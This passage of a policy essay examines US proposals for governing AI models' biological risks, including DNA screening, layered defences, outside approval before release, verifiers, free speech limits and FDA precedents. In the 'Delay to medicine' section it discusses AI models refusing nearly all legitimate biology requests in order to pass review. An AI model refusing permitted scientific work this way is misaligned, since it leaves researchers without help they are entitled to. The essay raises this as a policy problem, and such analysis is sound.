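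A US law could also affect foreign suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that companies abroad may adopt screening to keep their access to American customers, which could spread the practice faster than diplomacy would. Hopkins recommends aligning the American rules with international standards. This seems a good plan, although a supplier with no American customers would have little reason to follow the American rules.

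### RAND's nine measures

In August 2026, RAND proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Owens, they would control access to dangerous information, make the necessary materials harder to get, detect signs of misuse early, and deter people from trying. Controls on biological data and tools serve the first of these aims, and DNA screening serves the second.

RAND counts public health preparedness as a deterrent, although people usually think of it as a response. If a country can detect an outbreak and vaccinate people quickly, an attacker has less to gain. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals.

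Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Owens that the threat calls for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches". One reason is that possible attackers range from individuals to groups with a government's support, and no single measure would work well against all of them. DNA screening might stop an individual, but a government can make its own DNA. Fear of retaliation may deter a government, but it may not deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible.

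### GovAI's case for preventing accidents

Most of the safeguards described so far aim to stop people who mean harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, also from August, argues for more attention to *biosafety*, the prevention of accidents and other unintended harm. Laboratory accidents are frequent, though usually less serious than a deliberate attack could be. AI will probably lead more people to try more ambitious experiments. Some of these people will be hobbyists or work in poorly equipped laboratories, and they may lack the training to handle what they make, even if they mean well.

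GovAI wants four things first:

1. AI companies should ask for biosafety certificates or assurances before they give anyone managed access to the riskiest biological capabilities.
2. A central registry should collect accidents and near misses that involve AI and biology, building on systems such as the Select Agent Program's.
3. Insurers, funders and investors should consider biosafety standards before they support a project.
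4. Automated laboratories should have physical containment standards, and rules for when an experiment must stop so that a person can review it.

Requiring a biosafety certificate seems the most practical way to connect the old system with the new one. An AI company would then know that somebody has looked at the laboratory as well as the scientist's qualifications. People at small or foreign institutions without an American-style committee would need an alternative, or the requirement would exclude many of the researchers who already struggle to get access.

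The registry could be just as valuable, because nobody now has a good count of how often an AI model's bad advice leads to a dangerous laboratory mistake. Scientists will be reluctant to report their own errors if they could lose their funding for doing so, so the registry would probably need to protect people who report honestly.

GovAI calls biosafety the foundation of a layered defence but doesn't see it as a substitute for measures against catastrophic misuse. A safety course may prevent a spill, but it won't dissuade someone who wants to cause an outbreak. Tracking dangerous materials can help with both accidents and deliberate misuse, because it shows when a sample is in the wrong place, whatever the reason.

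### What several layers can and cannot do

Each organisation sees only part of a project: an AI company sees the questions, a DNA supplier the order, and a biosafety committee the planned experiment. If each independently stopped half of all dangerous projects, only one in eight would get past all three (0.5^3 = 12.5%). None of them would have to be especially good, which is a strong argument against relying on a single check that has to be right every time.

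The layers would also add to the burden on legitimate research. If each of the three layers independently and wrongly delayed 5% of harmless projects, about 14% of those projects would face at least one delay (1 − 0.95^3). That is a good reason to reserve the strictest checks for a small number of pathogens and capabilities.

The layers also aren't fully independent. A malicious scientist at a respected university might get trusted access to a model, pass a supplier's customer check and win a committee's approval, because all three rely partly on the university's reputation. Another check that relies on reputation would add little. Looking at what the scientist is doing, through sequence screening, records of model use and unannounced laboratory visits, would be more useful.

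The organisations could also share information. Under the new screening policy, approved screening systems will report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, and Anthropic shares information with governments when it thinks this appropriate. But no federal rule requires an AI company to warn DNA suppliers about a user it has banned for suspicious work on a virus. That user could order DNA the same day, and the supplier would have only the order and the user's own explanation to judge by.

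## Should approval by an outside body be required before release?

No US law requires a company to get outside approval before releasing an AI model. In 2026, members of Congress wrote several bills that would give outsiders a bigger role, and OpenAI and Anthropic published their own proposals. Few of these would require such approval. Some would require a test but let the developer ignore the result. The stronger ones would allow release by default but give an official the power to stop a dangerous model.

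### Tests that a developer could ignore

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has written two of the bills. The first, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), dates from July. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST to identify which abilities pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. A developer whose model had such abilities would have to give the NSA access to it, including its weights, at least 21 days before release.

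Neither the board nor the NSA could refuse a release. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that a developer wouldn't have to wait for the NSA to finish testing before releasing a model, and that the bill has no process for settling disagreements over results. A developer that violated the access requirement would face fines of at least $100,000 a day, unless it withdrew the model and handed it over within seven days of a warning. The NSA's security guidance would be voluntary.

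The bill's trigger suits biology well because it depends on what a model can do, not on how much computing power went into it. The board's membership is a weaker fit because NIST, the Treasury, the NSA, the Commerce Secretary and the federal cybersecurity agency would choose the government members, and no health or agriculture agency would choose any. The Commerce Secretary could pick a virologist as one of the outside experts but wouldn't have to.

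Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would reportedly give the government 45 days' access. On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a programme at the Department of Energy to assess AI risks and inform federal oversight. A developer that refused to take part couldn't deploy an advanced system, but a bad test result wouldn't by itself prevent deployment. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest", as quoted in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. The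 department is a reasonable choice, since its national laboratories do both classified weapons work and biological research.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June, also requires a test without giving the tester a veto. CAISI would have to evaluate leading models before release, but a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan (2026) concludes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to evaluate models on time. If CAISI were understaffed, the rule would remain law but have almost no effect.

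### Powers to stop a release

The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan in the House, is the most detailed bill with a power to block. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The largest developers would have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. If it determined that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

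The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even while the company was still developing it:

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary decision and lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
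3. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can challenge it in federal court in Washington.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

The bill is carefully designed, but it would not cover many biological models, including Evo 2. It lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so coverage could shrink as training becomes more efficient. This gap is the bill's biggest weakness in biology, and Congress could fix it by adding a narrow version of the Belfer Center's August proposal for federal power over smaller biological models.

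In September, Senator Cruz, Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar and Senate majority leader John Thune discussed a bill that would give the government a similar power to block some models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the senators hadn't published a text or settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. The draft would also require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, known as a *duty of care*, and let the Commerce Secretary ask for proof that they were doing so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

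The AI Kill Switch Act, also in the House, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). A kill switch is useful for a model that its developer still runs, but it would not affect copies of published weights.

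Anthropic wants a stronger check than OpenAI does. In 2025, Amodei urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. By June 2026, Anthropic was asking for mandatory independent tests and for the government to have the power to block or delay dangerous releases. Its proposal covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if the developer also has large AI revenue or research spending. Biological weapons are one of the proposal's four risk categories, according to Quartz (2026).

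### Private verifiers and legal protection

Private verification can also be voluntary. In 2026, Virginia's legislature told its Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether such a system would work. As SecureBio describes it, developers would submit their systems to expert bodies and earn a seal of approval if the systems met the safety benchmarks.

A seal might work for a risk that customers personally care about, such as a chatbot's effect on their children. It is less promising for pathogens, because most of the people who would suffer from an outbreak are not the ones choosing the chatbot. Some customers might prefer a model without the seal if it blocked fewer of their biology questions.

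There may also be too few qualified verifiers at first. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that there is no independent private market for this work yet, so the government must do it first and gradually hand it over to private verifiers. Even then, the group says, the government should keep the authority to act when those verifiers fail.

SecureBio's own proposal relies on incentives. The federal government would require independent biological tests for any model it buys or deploys. Developers that submitted models for testing and fixed the risks would get some protection from lawsuits over harm those models later contributed to. A company that now worries a bad test result will be used as evidence against it would have a reason to look for problems early.

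The protection is useful to developers only to the extent that it prevents lawsuits. After an outbreak, it might be impossible to prove that a particular model had helped, and the damage could exceed anything a company could pay. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The bill could complement SecureBio's proposal, even though the two seem opposed, because a greater risk of lawsuits makes the protection more attractive. Somebody would still have to judge whether a fix was good enough. SecureBio stands to gain work from any rule that encourages testing.

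| Design | Reviewer | What triggers it | Time allowed | Power to block | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's July bill | NSA, with tests from a federal board | Abilities that pose a serious risk | 21 days before release | No, only fines for withholding access | No process for disputed results |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Deploying an advanced system | No fixed testing period | Only if the developer won't take part | Ordinary courts |
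| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifier, then Commerce Secretary | Size of developer and model; imminent catastrophic risk for an order | 72 hours to refer a risk; orders last up to 45 or 90 days | Yes | Fast hearing, then federal court |
| September Senate draft | Undecided | The most advanced models | Unpublished | Yes | Federal court |
| Virginia's idea | Private verifier | The developer volunteers | Agreed with the verifier | No | Not needed |
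| SecureBio's proposal | Independent evaluator | A federal purchase, or the developer volunteers | Not fixed | No, though an agency could refuse to buy | Courts, if someone sues |

### One finding, two weeks before launch

Suppose one of the largest AI developers plans to release a model on 15 March. On 1 March, a private tester finds that the model gives more help with hazardous biology than its predecessor. The test was run on a computer, so nobody knows how much the model would help in a laboratory.

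| Rule in force | Who learns of the finding | Who decides about the launch | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | The developer | The developer | By 15 March, if it wants to change anything |
| Warner's July bill | The developer, and the NSA if its own tests find the same | The developer | The NSA has had access since 22 February and has two weeks left |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The developer, and the Department of Energy if its tests find the same | The developer, if it has taken part | By 15 March |
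| FRONTIER Act | The developer and its licensed verifier | The Commerce Secretary if the danger is imminent, otherwise the developer | The verifier has 72 hours to report an imminent danger |
| September Senate draft | Depends on who runs the tests | The government, if it judges the model unsafe | Unknown |
| Virginia's idea | The developer and its verifier, if it has one | The developer, perhaps without a seal | By 15 March |
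| SecureBio's proposal | The developer | The developer, which risks its legal protection if it fixes nothing | By 15 March; a court might review the choice years later |

Under most of these designs, the developer would still decide whether to release the model. Warner's second bill would have given the government access from 29 January, early enough for a good set of computer-based tests and a retest after a fix. But even 45 days is too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

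Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order followed by a final one could delay the launch for 135 days (45 + 90) before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding. However, the verifier might not refer this case at all, because "more help than its predecessor" could mean a slightly better answer to a question about growing cells, which is far from an imminent catastrophe. If every new model adds a little, each verifier could reasonably decide that the model under review doesn't create an emergency. A rule for biology probably needs a lower threshold for requiring protections, such as stronger filters or managed access, than for stopping a release.

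Panjabi offers a way to set such thresholds. In 2023, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the US national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained transmission between people. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with those from earlier years, found nothing unusual and didn't raise the alarm. The agreed trigger kept them from overreacting and would also have made a real emergency harder to dismiss.

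Panjabi's first trigger for AI, described earlier, concerns what a person without advanced expertise achieves with it. The finding on 1 March wouldn't meet that trigger, because it concerns the model alone. The tester's next step would be to give the model to some novices and see whether they solve problems they couldn't solve before. Two weeks could be enough for a small study on computers.

Panjabi pairs that trigger with independent testing before release, but this general policy doesn't specify what should happen to a particular model. Congress or a regulator would have to decide that. For example, if novices using the model beat a stated score, a rule might allow the developer to release it only with its biology capabilities limited to vetted users. The developer would know the consequence before training began, and nobody would have to negotiate it in the last two weeks before release.

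### What has happened since the November elections

None of these bills has become law. The Senate talks had already stalled by 29 September, the day Cruz stopped Warner's bill. Cruz said any committee vote would now have to wait for the session between the elections and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass by early January.

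Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will set the agenda from January 2027. Law360 reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who would normally become its chair, published a framework for catastrophic AI risks in October. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, privately asked party leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House.

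A power to block models is therefore more likely than it was in September, but it still needs Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any that pass Congress. In September, Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. Biology may be the easiest part to agree on, since Cruz has said the talks with Klobuchar and Thune are about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

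Both the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would override some state laws. Khan warns that Congress could override them years before the federal system works. Developers might then be released from their duties under California's law while CAISI was still designing its biological tests. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal tests are ready.

### Conflicts of interest on both sides

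The best argument for outside approval is that a developer earns the revenue from a launch while other people bear most of the biological risk. Even honest staff can find reasons to believe a reassuring test result when a competitor is about to release something better, whereas an outside reviewer wouldn't have a launch date to meet.

Companies do sometimes stop themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and officials have biases of their own. Everyone will blame a regulator that approves a model that later helps someone cause an outbreak, but probably nobody will notice if it delays a model that would have helped find a new antibiotic. Self-interest may therefore make regulators too slow to approve models, just as it may make companies too quick to release them. Some bias towards caution is acceptable for a risk as large as a pandemic, but the bias is a reason to limit the regulator's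 power to a few capabilities.

Private verifiers don't fully avoid the problem, because under the FRONTIER Act the developer hires its verifier. Public companies also hire their own auditors, with mixed results. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, report every year on whether verifiers remain independent of the AI industry. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, takes this as a sign that Congress remembers the lessons from finance. A better safeguard would be to have the Commerce Department assign the verifier and collect the fee.

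### Too few experts, and tests they can't discuss

An outside reviewer would need staff who understand both viruses and AI models, and few people do. Khan notes that no agreed methods exist for measuring even biological and cyber capability. If a law required approval starting next month, a reviewer might simply accept each company's own tests because it had nothing better to use.

The shortage is less serious than it looks because few models need review. Khan counts roughly five leading developers in the US and suggests that, with so few, a government-run assessor could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Perhaps a few dozen specialists could do the biological part of the reviews, if the government paid them well and borrowed others from its laboratories. Reviewing every biological AI tool would take far more people, which is another reason to choose carefully which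 ones to cover.

The government would have to keep its most sensitive test questions private, as SecureBio does. That secrecy would make it hard for a company to contest a failing grade, and outside scientists couldn't point out bad questions. Warner's July bill would get board members top-secret clearances and allow closed meetings, but King & Spalding notes that the bill doesn't explain how a company would take part in a classified review.

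A regulator could still publish the topics, the pass mark and the method of scoring. Experts with security clearances from outside the government could check the questions, and a judge could hear a company's appeal in private. This would be less open than ordinary regulation but much more open than the unpublished federal framework that developers deal with now.

### Delay to medicine

Researchers use general-purpose models to read papers, write code and plan experiments, so holding back a model for a few months could slow work on diseases that are killing people now. The harm would grow if every update needed a new review. A company might also make its model refuse nearly all biology requests, because that would be the quickest way to pass the review.

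Most of this harm is avoidable if the reviewer can restrict part of a model. The FRONTIER Act allows orders to restrict a model as well as orders to suspend it. In the example above, the company could launch on 15 March for programmers and accountants, send questions about hazardous biology to the previous model, and let vetted laboratories use the full version while testers finished their work. Cancer researchers would lose only the new model's improvements over the previous one, and only for a few weeks. A reviewer should also check how many harmless questions a model refuses. Otherwise, the rules will reward companies for models that refuse biologists' legitimate questions.

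Open-weight models are harder to approve with restrictions, because a developer can't reliably withhold part of what a model knows from people who download its weights. The reviewer would have to choose between release and no release. Wrongly approving a model could therefore be more dangerous, while refusing one could hurt scientists with little money, who often depend on open models.

### Political abuse and regulatory capture

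An official who can block a dangerous virology model could also threaten to block a model whose outputs criticise the president. After the June 2026 interventions, Senator Warner and four other Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). SecureBio says the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using Fable.

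Those events show that politicians already have some of this power, with few limits, even without a new law. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons, a time limit, a hearing and a report to Congress for each order. It would also bar federal officials from using other powers, such as export controls, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Commerce Secretary works for the president, and an official could still invent a different reason for a restriction. A body whose members serve fixed terms would be safer, though recent presidents have dismissed members of such bodies too.

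The opposite worry is *regulatory capture*, in which the companies control the regulator. The companies have the models, the data and many of the best experts, and a regulator that often updates its rules will keep asking them for advice. Khan describes such a body as "continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party". Warner's board would include experts who work for developers, though they would have to disclose their interests and stay out of decisions that directly benefited them or their employers.

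Large companies can also use strict rules against smaller competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The FRONTIER Act requires a verifier only from developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. That protects start-ups, but a start-up with a dangerous model would escape the closest scrutiny. For biology, it would be better to base the requirement on what a model can do and have the government pay for small developers' tests. Public consultation on the rules would also help, because rivals, patients and scientists could object if the largest companies wrote them to suit themselves.

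### Free speech

A US law requiring approval before release would probably face a First Amendment challenge. American courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraint*, which is when the government blocks speech before it is published. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A developer could argue that its model's code, weights or answers are also speech, and that requiring a licence to release them is therefore a prior restraint.

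Courts haven't settled how far that argument applies. A model also does things that a book doesn't, such as operating laboratory software, and the government has more freedom to regulate a product's functions than to regulate speech. In biology, however, much of the hazardous help is scientific information, which is closer to ordinary speech than a program that breaks into a computer is.

The nearest precedent for blocking publication of dangerous science is from 1979, when a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government could rely on a law that specifically restricted nuclear weapons data, and no comparable law covers pathogens. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The case suggests that a court may accept a restriction if the danger is grave enough, but that the restriction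 is pointless once the information is available elsewhere.

Lawmakers can take some guidance from a 1965 film censorship case, in which the Supreme Court said that a censor must act within a short, fixed time, bear the burden of proof, and get a prompt decision from a judge. The FRONTIER Act has time limits and puts the burden on the Secretary, so it would have a better chance in court than a law that let an agency delay a model indefinitely. A law should also cover only narrow capabilities, because a rule against models that "discuss pathogens" would affect much legitimate science.

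### Models that escape the rule

An American law would have little influence over a Chinese laboratory that publishes its model weights for anyone to download. If the law delayed only American companies' releases, someone looking for hazardous help could use a foreign open model such as DeepSeek-V3.1 instead, and honest researchers might do the same to avoid the filters on American models.

This is a good reason to seek agreement with China, but it does little to justify releasing the leading models without review. A foreign model that answers every question is less dangerous than a leading model if its answers are worse. As long as open models trail the best closed ones by some months, review in the United States would give vaccine makers and DNA suppliers a little time to prepare.

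Review before release matters most for American developers that publish weights, because they can't tighten the filters afterwards. If Congress wants to require approval for only one kind of general-purpose model, the most capable open-weight models would be a sensible choice. Requiring approval for them would also be the most difficult choice politically, because many scientists and small companies rely on them.

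### What drug licensing can teach

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long decided whether companies may sell new medicines, and its history is useful to anyone setting a deadline for this kind of review. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA hadn't objected within a set time, normally 60 days. In 1960, an application for thalidomide reached Frances Kelsey, a reviewer who thought the safety evidence was poor. She kept asking for more data, and each request restarted the review period. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries, but in few in the United States.

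Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected by a deadline. Congress then changed the law to require the FDA's approval and proof that the drug worked. OpenAI's blueprint resembles the older system but is weaker, because CAISI couldn't object even within the deadline. A default in the developer's favour protects companies from a slow regulator, but it leaves the public depending on a reviewer stubborn enough to keep objecting. A compromise for AI would be to extend the deadline automatically if early tests found a serious biological risk.

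The FDA also shows that a regulator can be quick if it has enough staff. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers. It now aims to decide on most new drugs within about ten months of accepting an application, or six for priority cases. It authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use 21 days after the company applied, although its staff had been following the trials for months. AI developers could pay similar fees, as long as the fees didn't depend on the outcome of the review.

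Approval can also come with conditions. In 1998 the FDA allowed the sale of thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, but only through a programme that registered doctors, pharmacies and patients. This is much like managed access. Drug makers also need permission for major changes to an approved product, and an AI regulator would need a similar rule for changes to biological filters.

FDA drug approval is a poor model for AI, and regulators can't simply copy its timeline. Developers change models and safeguards constantly, so test results can soon be out of date, whereas a drug's trial results still apply a year later because the molecule hasn't changed. A ten-month review would also last longer than many leading models remain the best available.

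AI reviewers would also have less direct evidence than drug regulators. A drug trial measures benefits and side effects in people who take the drug, and a large enough trial will detect a side effect that harms one patient in a hundred. Nobody can run a trial in which would-be attackers try to start a pandemic, so an AI reviewer would have to infer the danger from harmless substitutes, and the most important event might be too improbable to measure. A licence for an AI model would therefore give less assurance than a drug licence, because it would show only that the model passed the best tests available, without direct measurement of the harm those tests are meant to prevent.
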